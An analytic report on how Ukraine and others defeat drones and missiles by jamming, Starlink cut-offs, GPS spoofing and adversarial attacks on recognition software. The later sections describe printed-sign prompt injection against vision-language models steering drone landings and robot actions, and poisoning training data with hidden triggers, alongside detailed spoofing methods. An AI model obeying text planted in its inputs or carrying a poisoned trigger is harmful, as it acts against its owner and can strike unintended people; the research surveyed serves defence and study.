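A drone must fly high to receive a radio signal from far away, because the curvature of the Earth blocks the signal at low altitude. In April 2026 Beskrestnov put the maximum distance at 220 km for a drone flying very high, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Shahed-type drones fly deeper into Ukrainian rear using relay drones* (2026). By then, remotely controlled drones were reaching Kyiv from the north and Odesa from the south.

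A mesh network is harder to break the more routes it has. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025) reported that Russian operators could keep control even after Ukraine had shot down 80% of the drones. That can only be true of a dense network. Euromaidan Press' *For first time, Russia merged two separate drone types* points out that when a single Gerbera, a cheap foam drone, relays control to a group of Molniyas, losing the Gerbera cuts them all off. Each relay also delays the video slightly. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua notes that this makes the method poor for hitting fast-moving targets but adequate for fixed ones such as railways and fuel depots.

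In late September, Russia released footage of a strike on the Inkom business centre in Kyiv. The drone had kept sending video and responding to its operator despite jammers throughout the city. Beskrestnov attributed this to a second jet-powered drone that circled above the site at almost 3 km, relaying the signal and filming the attack. A relay so close to the attacking drone removes most of a jammer's usual distance advantage, and a few powerful jammers would probably not have restored it.

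Ukraine's leadership set new electronic warfare tasks on 6 October (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks*). By 2 November, Beskrestnov had announced a network to jam mesh radio across Kyiv (Safronov, 2026, *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications*). By his account, workers installed antennas and equipment at hundreds of locations in a few weeks, and all the major Ukrainian jammer manufacturers worked around the clock to supply them. He said the General Staff, two ministries, the National Security and Defence Council and the president's office took part, and that the job was hard to organize as well as technically hard.

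He also said that the network had forced Russia to pause, modify its drones and look for other technical solutions. This is the only public evidence of what the network achieved in its first weeks, and it comes from an official who helps shape the policy. The claim is plausible, however, because the mesh radios let an operator pick out a specific building. Without the operator, a drone can still fly to a point on a map, but nothing else on board can pick out a building as well.

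### What a weapon does when its link fails

On 2 December, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs, killing nine people and damaging four apartment buildings, the National Opera and the German embassy. Beskrestnov wrote that evening that two jamming systems now protected the capital, one against satellite navigation and the other against radio control. The drones, guided by their onboard systems, were therefore striking more or less anywhere (Stanovych, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv*, 2026). NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) also reports his warning that electronic warfare can neither bring down a Shahed nor direct it to a particular area.

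Some readers took this to mean that the jamming was to blame for the deaths, but Beskrestnov rejected that the next day, according to KP.UA's *Дрони атакують "куди попало"* (2026). By then, 13 people had died in two days of attacks. In 24 Канал's *ЗСУ роблять усе, що можуть* (2026), he says that the drones cross Ukraine at 5 to 8 km and drop sharply before Kyiv to avoid radar. He says they hit buildings because they fly so low and the people who programmed the descent made mistakes. According to him, a jammed drone stays in the air and circles over the city and its suburbs in search of a signal, which makes it much easier to shoot down.

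His two explanations could both be true, since jamming can make a drone miss its intended target and a badly programmed descent can then send it into a block of flats. The casualty figures cannot show whether the network saved lives overall, because nobody knows what the 29 drones would have hit with operators in control. Before the network existed, operators attacked bridges, warehouses and factories. Jamming probably protects some of these targets but scatters the damage more widely, so it is much more worthwhile over fields than over a capital city.

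A jammer's success depends heavily on what the weapon's designers programmed it to do when its link fails. Many hobby drones hover, land or fly home. Shaheds normally search for a target until they run out of fuel, although Beskrestnov says that Russia used a different procedure on 2 December. If a drone also loses satellite navigation, it can continue from its last known position towards a set point, using a compass, an altimeter and other instruments. Some Russian drones now also have Susanin, a camera system that navigates by the view of the ground but is still inaccurate.

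Jamming can turn a remotely piloted weapon into an autonomous one. A Shahed that loses its operator and starts looking for a target by itself meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. The defender has then removed the operator, who was the most accurate part of the system, but the warhead is still in the air under software control.

The designer of an autonomous weapon with a recall link faces a harder choice about what the weapon should do when it loses contact with its owner. If it abandons its mission, the target can defeat it with a jammer, without forging an order. If it carries on, jamming won't save the target and will also prevent the owner from calling off the attack. A target that expects a ceasefire, or thinks the owner launched by mistake, would be foolish to jam a weapon that carries on, but it may not know which kind it is facing.

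An intermediate design could continue for a limited time without contact and then destroy itself or come down somewhere harmless. The jammer would then have to block the link for that whole time. A longer limit would make the weapon harder to defeat but leave it out of its owner's control for longer.

### Denial by the company that runs the link

Armed forces that use a commercial satellite service depend on a company that can disconnect them. Russian forces were using unauthorized terminals for Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite internet service, to fly drones and stream their video to headquarters. In late January 2026, Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov's team asked SpaceX to help stop this. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Responds to Russia's Starlink Use*, the company first imposed a speed limit of 75 km/h on terminals, because Russian drones flew faster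 than Ukrainian ones. Ukraine then drew up a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX disconnected the rest.

Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026) suggests that Ukraine and SpaceX delayed cutting off Russian forces' Starlink terminals because Ukrainian troops had many more unverified terminals than the Russians did. A provider can cut off every terminal in a region at once, but to cut off only one side, it needs a way to tell the two sides' terminals apart.

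The cut-off probably did considerable harm to Russian operations. The Insider reported in *No connection* that Ukraine then retook more than 200 square kilometres in under a week, but considered it too early to judge the long-term effect. Soldiers used Starlink for much more than drones, so this gain is poor evidence of what losing drone links alone would do. The Institute for the Study of War found in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit distant supply lines. It expected the campaign to continue by other means, including mesh networks, and the attacks on Kyiv in the autumn confirmed this.

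Authentication does not stop the provider from blocking orders, because the provider can stop carrying the messages without forging anything. But if the owner and the weapon authenticate orders with a key that the provider does not have, the provider cannot command the weapon. It then has roughly the powers of a jammer, except that it needs no equipment near the weapon and the owner cannot destroy it with artillery.

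In October SpaceX restricted StarShield, the military version of Starlink, so that terminals on Ukrainian drones worked only at up to about 160 km/h, which is too slow for jet-powered drones. According to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026), Beskrestnov said that Ukraine's forces had no warning and that several missions failed as a result. The effect may have been wider, because a Ukrainian corps near Huliaipole told NV that it had cancelled some missions (*Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h*, 2026).

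Accounts differ on who wanted the restriction. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) states as fact that SpaceX acted at the request of the White House. Katola's *New Starlink restrictions disrupt Ukrainian drone missions* (2026) reports this only as a suggestion by the activist Serhii Sternenko, while Beskrestnov links the decision more vaguely to the political situation. There is no public evidence that Russia asked for the restriction. Still, a target might be able to get a link restricted without asking the company, by persuading the company's government that the strikes are undesirable. This method is open mainly to states with diplomatic influence and works only against weapons that need the provider's link after launch.

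## False satellite-navigation signals

Most long-range drones find their position using satellite navigation systems such as GPS, so a target can try to mislead them with false signals even if the drones have no command link.

### How a drone calculates its position

Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own orbit. A receiver uses the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites to calculate its distance from each and then its position. The signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. Civil signals are also unencrypted and unauthenticated, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), so a receiver cannot check who sent them. Armed forces have encrypted signals, which are much harder to imitate.

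Drones also carry sensors that need no outside signal. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure motion, an altimeter measures height and a magnetic compass gives the heading. A drone can estimate its position by adding its measured movements to a known starting point, a method called inertial navigation, but small measurement errors accumulate. Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones* puts the error at around 2 km for every 100 km that a weapon flies without satellite navigation.

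A program called a Kalman filter combines these sources. It predicts the drone's position from its measured motion, then corrects the prediction with each new satellite position, giving more weight to whichever source is more reliable. For example, if the predicted position is 100 metres east of the start and the satellite position is 103 metres east, a filter that gives the satellite position two-thirds of the weight estimates 102 metres east.

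The filter offers some protection against crude spoofing. If the satellite position jumps by a kilometre in one second and the accelerometers have measured no matching acceleration, a well-designed system can reject the new position. A slow drift is much harder to detect, because it looks like the inertial errors that satellite positions are used to correct.

### Capturing the receiver and leading it away

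A careful spoofer first sends counterfeit signals that match the real ones at the drone's antenna, so the drone's calculated position does not change. The spoofer then makes the counterfeits slightly stronger than the real signals, and the receiver follows them. Gradually shifting the counterfeits then shifts the position the receiver calculates. Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014), in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, count a drone as captured once the spoofer can eventually dictate its estimates of position and velocity. They distinguish covert spoofing, which tries to avoid detection by the receiver and the navigation filter, from overt spoofing, which doesn't.

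Captured drones move in the opposite direction to the false drift. Suppose the owner has ordered a drone to hover over a point, and the spoofer adds a false drift of 2 metres a second to the east. Three lines of arithmetic describe the result:

- estimated position = true position + false offset
- the autopilot flies the drone so that estimated position = ordered position
- therefore true position = ordered position − false offset

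| Time | False offset | Position the drone calculates | True position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | none | ordered point | ordered point |
| 10 seconds | 20 metres east | ordered point | 20 metres west |
| 30 seconds | 60 metres east | ordered point | 60 metres west |

The table assumes that the filter fully follows the false signal and that the autopilot corrects at once, whereas a real drone would lag a little. An owner relying on the drone's reported position would see it hovering where it should be.

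The same arithmetic applies to a weapon flying to fixed coordinates. If a drone is flying north at 50 metres a second towards a target an hour away, a false eastward drift of 2 metres a second turns its course west by only about 2 degrees, but after an hour the drone is 7.2 km west of the target. Small errors therefore protect a building if the spoofer can keep them up for long enough. Turning the drone round would take a much larger false movement, which would be more likely to conflict with the readings from its other sensors.

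### The White Sands test

On 19 June 2012, a University of Texas team captured a drone in this way at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls it the first known unequivocal demonstration that this was feasible. The US Department of Homeland Security had invited researchers to test ideas about weaknesses in civil GPS, and agreed to this experiment provided the team brought its own staff, equipment and target drone.

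*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a spoofing test on a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 unmanned helicopter about 1.5 metres long, of a type that police forces used. The drone hovered 15 to 20 metres above a sandy basin while the spoofer transmitted counterfeit signals from a hilltop 620 metres away. The signals captured the drone's receiver instantly. The team then made them indicate a movement that had not happened, and the drone flew the opposite way to compensate. A safety pilot stood by to take over.

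In the vertical part of the test, a false GPS signal misled the Hornet Mini even though its altimeter should have prevented this. The drone measured its height with the altimeter and ignored the height from GPS, but its filter used the GPS vertical speed to predict the next height, so a false climb still affected the estimate. The autopilot responded by descending, and the safety pilot took control just before the drone hit the ground.

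Across this test and a rehearsal on campus, the team achieved short-term control in three dimensions. They concluded that making a drone crash with a spoofer is not difficult "but fine-grained control certainly is". Once the spoofer has captured the receiver, the autopilot can no longer correct the drone's true position, so the spoofer's operator has to. The operator must know where the drone is, to within metres and in real time, and predict how its autopilot will react and where it is trying to go. In a later paper, Kerns and colleagues likewise claim only "rudimentary control" in their field test, which ended in navigation errors that made the drone crash.

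It is less clear how typical the drone was. Shepard and colleagues wrote that it was in its "stock" configuration and that they had made no special alterations. But according to Rees (2012), in *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests*, the drone's maker, Adaptive Flight, said that all its products came with a mode for flying without GPS and that this mode was off during the test. The company explained that the purpose was to test a drone that relied on GPS.

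Both statements can be true if switching off a standard function doesn't count as an alteration. In that case, the test shows that a spoofer can capture a drone that depends on civil GPS, but not that it can capture a Hornet Mini with all its protections on. However, the company did not show that its GPS-free mode would have saved the drone. A backup mode only helps if something on board detects the false signal, and the Texas spoofer was built to leave no obvious clues. Shepard and colleagues recommended combining detection with a backup mode.

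The conditions also strongly favoured the attackers, who owned the drone, knew its exact position and knew it had been ordered to stay still. A defender facing a loitering munition would have none of these advantages.

### Did Iran capture the RQ-170 by spoofing?

The Texas team had become interested in drones because of the American RQ-170 lost over Iran in late 2011, which Iranian television showed almost intact. *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, in the Christian Science Monitor, gave the most detailed version of Iran's account. An unnamed engineer working on the captured aircraft said that Iranian specialists had jammed its communications, which put it on autopilot, and then fed it false GPS positions so that it landed in Iran at what it calculated was its home base in Afghanistan. The engineer attributed the damage to the aircraft's underside to a difference of a few metres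 in altitude between the two places.

The engineer also said that the team did not have to break into the remote-control signals. If the account is true, Iran diverted and captured the RQ-170 without sending it a command.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* reports several objections from American experts. Dennis Gormley of the University of Pittsburgh doubted that Iranian air defences could have found a stealth aircraft, although an aviation website replied that a jamming system Iran had recently bought from Russia might have picked up its transmissions. The aircraft also used encrypted GPS signals. Harry Raduege, a retired Air Force general, argued that a country with such a capability would not reveal it. Raduege's objection is weak because the engineer did not at first know that the newspaper would publish the story.

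Encryption is a more serious problem for the Iranian account, although Shepard and colleagues mention a conjecture that the drone might have switched to unencrypted civil signals when Iran jammed the military ones. They still consider Iran's claims "highly questionable".

The distance is another reason for doubt. The aircraft came down about 225 km inside Iran, so to mistake that place for a base in Afghanistan, its calculated position would have had to be wrong by at least that much. An error that large would take about 31 hours to build up at the 2 metres a second in the example above. Iran would have needed a much faster drift or a sudden jump, and the inertial sensors of an expensive military aircraft should have revealed either. The landing itself would not have required fine control from the ground, though, because the autopilot would fly its own approach if the false offset stayed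 constant.

The American denials are not conclusive either. Officials first suspected a fault in the navigation system and said there was no evidence of hacking, but Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) said it was unclear how they would know. According to SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn't Down Captured Drone*, the Air Force chief of staff, Norton Schwartz, later said that the service knew the cause and that Iran had nothing to do with it, but he did not say what the cause was.

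Iran's account is unproven, and a malfunction is more likely. Iran would have had to find the aircraft, defeat or bypass its encryption and mislead its other sensors, whereas a malfunction requires only one thing to go wrong. The White Sands test did not make Iran's account much more credible, because the Texas team used civil signals against a small helicopter hovering 620 metres away.

### Ukraine's "lost" drones

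The wartime evidence is much larger. In late 2024 Ukraine began to report that many Russian drones were "lost", meaning that nobody had shot them down but they had not reached their targets. Vakulina (2024), in *Lost and spoofed*, gives figures for two attacks:

| Attack | Launched | Shot down | Lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | 105 | 78 | 23 | 22% |
| Night of 1 December 2024 | 110 | 52 | 50 | 45% |

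John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, attributed the losses to spoofing, some of it by a Ukrainian system called Pokrova. He told Vakulina that the Shaheds' satellite receivers could detect attempts at jamming, but that spoofing was "more subtle". Map apps on Ukrainians' phones were placing their owners inside Russia or Belarus, which supported this explanation because jamming alone would normally leave a phone without a satellite position.

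The number of drones "lost" is still a poor measure of spoofing, because the Institute for the Study of War, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2024), included decoys in the count and attributed the losses to electronic warfare in general. Some of the drones may also have failed without any interference.

Drones that crossed a border are better evidence of diversion. The monitoring group Belarusian Hajun counted nine flying into Belarus in July 2024, 49 in October and 151 in November. Hardie suggested that they went there instead of back to Russia because a spoofer has to change a drone's course gradually. But the 151 drones were only about 6% of the more than 2,500 that Russia launched in November, so most of the lost drones must have ended up elsewhere.

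Ukraine also had limited control over where the drones went next. Of 145 that entered Belarus in December, 36 flew back to Ukraine or Russia and 109 disappeared, according to Espreso's *390 Russian Shaheds enter Belarus in 2024* (2025). The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL estimates that at least 700 Russian drones have entered Belarus since July 2024. Not all of them were necessarily spoofed, because Russia may route some through Belarus on purpose, according to Euromaidan Press' *July records 96 Russian drones flying from Ukraine into Belarus, Belsat says* (2025).

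Russia can use the same method. In May 2026, Nasha Niva's *Has Russia switched on a powerful EW-"magnet" in Kaliningrad?* relayed a British press report that false coordinates might be sending Ukrainian drones off course near the Baltic states, without anyone taking over their controls.

### Missiles that miss

A Ukrainian unit called Night Watch uses an electronic warfare system named Lima against the Kinzhal, a ballistic missile that Russian aircraft launch and that few air defence systems can shoot down. *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports that, according to the unit's commander, known as Alkhimyk, only one of 59 Kinzhals fired at places Lima protected hit. The head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's Land Forces confirmed the figure. Lima's maker, Cascade Systems, said the system had also diverted 33 cruise missiles and more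 than 10,000 drones in the first three months of 2026 (Hubina, *Ukrainian electronic warfare system Lima has downed 26 Kinzhal missiles*, 2026).

All of these figures come from people who built, operate or oversee the system. They are also hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian Air Force's count of 86 Kinzhals fired at the whole country in the four years to February 2026. If 59 Kinzhals were fired at places Lima protected between the summer of 2025 and April 2026, Russia must have fired most of its Kinzhals in less than a year and aimed them mainly at those places. That is possible, since the two counts cover slightly different periods, but they may also use different definitions.

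There is some evidence from the Russian side that Kinzhals miss. A Russian military blogger published satellite images of craters up to 144 metres from the missiles' targets, according to *How 'Spoofing' Is Diverting Russian Missiles Into Empty Fields*. A miss of that size would save a bunker, but in a city the missile would hit something else. Alkhimyk claims that the related Iskander missile now misses by between 100 metres and over a kilometre, where 10 metres used to be normal.

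It is unclear how much of this is spoofing. Lima combines jamming, false positions and what Alkhimyk calls a cyberattack on the receiver. The cyberattack makes the receiver load incorrect satellite data, which it keeps using for a long time after leaving the protected area. Jamming alone could account for many of the misses. With an inertial error of 2 km per 100 km, a missile that lost the satellite signal 50 km from the target would miss by about a kilometre. If it lost the signal 7 km from the target, the error would be enough to produce the 144-metre miss.

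Some of the false positions are implausible. 404 Media's *Ukraine Is Jamming Russia's 'Superweapon' With a Song* reports that Kinzhal missiles received a position in Lima, Peru. A missile is in the air for only a few minutes, which is too short to lead it gradually from Ukraine to South America, so the purpose is presumably to make its navigation useless. The missile then falls wherever its speed and remaining sensors take it, so this method is very effective at defeating a missile but gives the defender little control over where it lands.

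### Does redirection still work?

By December 2026 Ukrainian officials were describing much more modest results. Beskrestnov said that electronic warfare cannot direct a Shahed to a particular area. This seems to contradict the reports from 2024 and Cascade Systems' claim, made eight months before his statement, that its system diverts weapons to the safest possible zones.

Russian countermeasures probably explain part of the change. Russia has added antennas that filter out false signals, which roughly doubled the number of jammers needed per drone, according to *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026). Some drones now also navigate by stored images of the ground (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*).

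Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, calculates that the share of all Shahed-type drones, including decoys, that hit something also rose, from about 3% in January and February 2025 to 17% in December. He attributes the rise partly to the new antennas, but also to live video control, targets closer to the border and the large number of drones, so the increase doesn't measure how much spoofing has weakened.

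Kyiv's satellite jamming also differs in aim from the operations of 2024, since it only has to deny drones their position. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine has months before Russian drones get satellite navigation* (2026), Beskrestnov says that the city needs about 32 transmitters around a drone, wherever it flies, to overcome the antennas, which meant installing equipment "literally on every building". He expects that within six months to a year Russia will have enough of its new Rassvet communication satellites to guide drones by them as well. To counter that, he says, Ukraine will need a third system, completely different from the two over Kyiv.

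False signals can pull a drone gradually off course for an hour while it crosses 300 km of countryside, but they have little time to do so once it is over a capital.

Redirection may never have been as precise as it sounded. In 2024 Ukraine pushed drones off course, some of them into Belarus, but there is no good evidence that it could land a drone in a chosen place. *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (Trench Art, December 2025) comes closest, reporting that spoofing had tricked some Shaheds into landing. Beskrestnov's statement is therefore probably accurate for Kyiv in late 2026, but it is weaker evidence about open country or about older weapons without the new antennas.

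### Why spoofing diverts but seldom seizes

GPS spoofing lets attackers hijack a drone's flight path, but contrary to what Yu and colleagues write, they need much more than that to steal the drone. A weapon uses navigation signals to get the time and calculate its position. The signals cannot carry an order to turn back, disarm or attack something else, so a spoofed weapon continues its owner's mission in the wrong place.

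A defender who wants a drone to fall in a particular field must know which coordinates its owner entered, because the drone will actually end up at those coordinates minus the false offset. If the defender's guess at the coordinates is off by 3 km, the drone will land 3 km from the field. The defender must also keep tracking the drone's true position, as the Texas team had to.

Steering drones with false signals is harder still in a mass attack. All the receivers captured by a single spoofing transmitter calculate the same position, wherever they really are. The transmitter can match one drone's true position and gradually lead it away, but if a hundred drones are spread over a region, the same signal makes their calculated positions jump suddenly by many kilometres. This may confuse all the drones without giving the defender control over where any of them go.

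An attacker comes closest to seizing an aircraft when it is programmed to fly home and land, as in Iran's account of the RQ-170. One-way attack drones do not return, so a diverted one usually crashes or explodes somewhere else.

If an autonomous weapon's software can recognize a fuel tank from a kilometre away, false signals that divert the weapon by 300 metres may make no difference, because its camera will still find the tank. A larger diversion moves the whole search area. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates would then probably hit a field, but an autonomous weapon would search the new area for something that resembles a target, and attack it if it found one.

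## Deceiving the sensors and the target-recognition software

A weapon with no radio or satellite receiver still has to find its target with a camera, heat sensor or radar, and a defender can change what those sensors pick up. Armies have long done this with paint, netting and dummy tanks. Patterns that mean nothing to a person can also make recognition software based on machine learning fail. Harvard's Belfer Center pointed out in 2019 that a physical object, such as a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, can now serve as a cyber attack.

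### The smallest change that alters the output

A recognition program takes an image, which is a list of numbers for the brightness of its pixels, and returns a label such as "tank". If f is the program, x the image and δ a change to the image, the standard way to find an adversarial input is to

- minimize ‖δ‖, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

The attacker looks for the smallest change δ that makes the program return a different label. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, for instance the largest alteration to any one pixel. Any other label is enough to hide a tank. To make the program report a tank where there is none, the attacker has to meet a stricter condition, f(x + δ) = "tank".

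An invented example shows why small changes to an image can be enough to deceive recognition software. A very simple program multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports a tank if the total is above zero. For one image, the total is 150. Randomly brightening or darkening every pixel by 2 levels (out of 255) would typically move the total by only about 2, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can choose whether to brighten or darken each pixel so that every change lowers the total. The total then falls by 200 (10,000 × 0.01 × 2) to −50, and the program no longer reports a tank, although a person would notice almost no difference.

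Attackers who don't know the program can practise on a substitute. In a RAND study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much less effective this makes their attacks. The test program labelled 73% of a standard set of small pictures correctly. Attackers with full knowledge of it cut that to 8%, and attackers who had to guess its design and train a substitute on their own pictures cut it to 18%. Not knowing the program was therefore only a modest handicap in the laboratory. Ukraine may not face that handicap with the Molniya, because its object-recognition code was readable in the wreckage.

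The RAND attackers changed the pixels directly, which nobody on the ground can do to a camera in flight. A defender has to change the object itself, and the camera may view it from any distance and angle, in sun or shade. Attackers therefore look for a pattern p that works on average:

- minimize, over all patterns p, the average of L(f(t(p))) over many conditions t

Here t is a random combination of conditions such as viewing angle, brightness and colour, and L is a number that gets smaller as the output gets closer to what the attacker wants. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used a formula of this kind to design umbrellas that mislead drones. A pattern that works under so many conditions is usually large and easy to see, but that matters little if no person is watching the video.

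Attackers can use adversarial inputs and related methods in four ways:

| Attack | What the attacker must know or control | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a target | The recognition program, or a similar one to practise on | Defeat, if the weapon finds nothing else to attack |
| Creating a false target | What the weapon is looking for and, for printed text, the owner's standing instructions to the software | Diversion |
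| Steering a tracker | The tracking program or a similar one, and sometimes the exact camera mount | Defeat, or diversion to another object |
| Poisoning training data | A way to influence the images the owner collects, or their labels | Defeat or diversion of every weapon trained on them |

### Hiding vehicles and people

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, designed patterns to hide cars from a program that detects vehicles from above. In digital tests, strips laid around a car worked best, cutting the program's confidence that a car was there by 86%, compared with 73% for a sheet on the roof.

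Outdoors the order was reversed, and the roof sheet worked better than the strips. The outdoor figures, which Woo and Lee credit to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, come from three cars filmed from about 40 and 60 metres up. On a side street, a roof sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres reduced the program's confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level, while the strips reduced it to 43% in one test and 75% in another. This is probably because the strips have to lie in exactly the right place, whereas the sheet moves with the car. Even the sheet was unreliable in a car park, where confidence stayed at 75% of normal in one case. Lower confidence hides a car only if it falls below the minimum that the weapon's designer has set for an attack.

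The on-screen results also suggest that attackers could often use a simpler pattern. On a standard measure of accuracy, the program scored 56% on clean images and 6% when the cars had the specially designed roof pattern. A random pattern of the same size lowered the score to 20%. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to their design, but by this measure, the random pattern produced more than two-thirds of the same drop.

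Other studies of vehicles have similar limits. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that more practical camouflage was less effective at hiding vehicles. The "real-world" tests in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used toy-sized cars at 1:24 scale.

Heat sensors are also vulnerable. In *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), people wearing cold patches evaded thermal-camera detectors in 93% of physical tests, and the patches did not have to be redesigned for each person or scene. But *AdvDyn* (2026) argues that fixed thermal patches adapt poorly to new surroundings, and proposes electronically controlled surfaces that can change how much heat they give off. A soldier who moves from a warm road to a cold field would need a surface like this or solid cover, such as a wall.

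### Printed signs as false targets

Some experimental drones use vision-language models, which take pictures and text together and answer in words. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, showed that printed text in front of the camera can mislead these models. In one task, a drone's software had to find a Santa Cruz police car, and it mistook an ordinary black car for one when the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" were added to the car's image. Attacks of this kind succeeded in 92% of tests on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and in 91% of tests on pictures that the attackers had not used to design the text. On a smaller open model, InternVL, success fell from 93% to 67% on new pictures. If a weapon identified targets this way, a sticker on a car could cause the weapon to attack it, regardless of who was inside.

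In a flight simulator, a drone that had to choose between two roofs always landed on the clear one. After researchers put a "Safe to land" sign on the roof covered in debris, it landed there in 92% of runs. They also tested printed signs on a small ground robot facing an obstacle. GPT-4o told the robot to proceed in 88% of tests with the sign on the obstacle and 93% with the sign beside it, compared with 4% without a sign. For InternVL, the figures were 54%, 42% and 17%. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation included the risk of a collision but gave the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

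This attack is a diversion because the model treated the sign as information about the scene. If a weapon obeyed a sign as though its owner had written it, the enemy would control the weapon without needing a radio or a stolen key. Burbano and colleagues imagine a sign that makes a police drone reboot and fall, but they did not test one.

They didn't fly a real drone either. Their attackers could also query the model beforehand and knew its system prompt, the standing instructions that set its task. An enemy would struggle to get that access to a military system unless it recovered one intact. The choice of words and colours made a large difference, so a soldier who simply held up a sign would probably do much worse.

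Later work is somewhat encouraging for defenders of these models. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) confirms that the models are highly sensitive to text in a scene, but notes that existing attacks are often unreliable when physical conditions vary. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested 20 printed prompts on software that directs robots to handle objects. Three simple defences, including one that masks text before the model receives the image, substantially reduced the attacks' success, though the reduction varied by model. The defence in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) compares a sign with the rest of the scene, and rejected a "Safe to land" sign on a roof where people were standing.

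A driverless car can't ignore all text, because some signs are true and important. A weapon has less need to read, so its designer could mask text with little loss, although the weapon would then miss the word "ambulance".

### Steering a tracker

A drone that films a moving person has a tracking program that draws a box around them in each frame. The drone keeps its distance by keeping the box the same size, moving forward when the box shrinks. The umbrellas in FlyTrap exploit this by making the tracker draw its box around a small part of the pattern. Because apparent width is inversely proportional to distance, the effect is easy to calculate:

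- new distance = original distance × (width of the false box ÷ width of the true box)

If the false box is half as wide as it should be, a drone that started 12 metres away will stop at 6 metres.

Xie and colleagues first attacked tracking programs whose internals they knew. Their best umbrellas brought the drone within half a metre in every test, but the researchers were carrying the drone by hand and moving it forward as its software would have done. They then flew three consumer drones, whose software they had not seen, ten times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. In 60% of flights it came within 9 metres, which is close enough for a net gun, but it never crashed. Two lighter drones that normally follow at about 2 metres crashed in 60% and 80% of flights. Only one of the umbrella designs worked on the commercial drones, and its pattern happened to resemble a standing person.

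Xie and colleagues suggest that people could use the method to defend themselves against drones carrying explosives. That seems unwise, because a one-way attack drone is already flying toward its target, and an umbrella that draws it closer would help it hit. The method could help someone capture a surveillance drone, but a person under attack would want the box to slide off to one side instead.

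In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) came closer to that by using sound to disturb the motorized mount that steadies a drone's camera. In simulation, the tracker switched to another object chosen by the attacker in 75% of trials, and either switched or lost its target in 94%. More sophisticated trackers resisted the attack no better, and some switched more often because they were good at finding another object to follow. On a commercial drone in flight, the tracker switched in 60% of trials, and either switched or lost its target in 80%.

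The flight results depended on a device that the researchers had attached to the drone. An attacker who could do that to an enemy's munition before launch could disable it more simply. A loudspeaker also worked without touching the drone, but only with the drone on a bench. The attacker must have an identical camera mount to study, and there must be a second object of the same kind near the real target. The attack would redirect the weapon to that object, for example from the targeted truck to someone else's.

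### Poisoning the training data

Data poisoning changes what the software learns in training, long before the weapon reaches its target. Suppose a state trains its drones on thousands of labelled pictures of enemy trucks, and the enemy adds several hundred pictures of trucks with a white stripe, labelled "not a target". The program may learn to ignore any truck with a stripe. It would still recognize trucks without one, so ordinary tests might not reveal the problem. Poisoned pictures could also teach it to attack something harmless.

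The enemy could add the pictures by breaking into the owner's computers or by tampering with a supplier's product. It might not need to hack anything if the owner trains its software on combat footage, because the enemy partly decides what appears in that footage. If the owner's staff labelled dummy tanks as real, the program would learn to look for dummies. This would be cheap, but the enemy would have little control over the result and might never find out whether it had worked.

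There is less evidence for poisoning than for the other three attacks. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes poisoning as a theoretical risk in its *SABER* programme, which is building a team to attack battlefield AI and find its weaknesses. Stealing the training data without changing it may be more useful to an attacker. In the RAND experiment, attackers who had the training pictures and knew the program's design reduced its accuracy to 10%, compared with 8% when they had the program itself.

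An intruder who already has access to the system may not need adversarial inputs. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are then often more practical than mathematical ones. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), on the US Air Force, likewise calls strong cyber defence the first protection against "many (probably most)" adversarial attacks.

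### How far the tests are from fielded weapons
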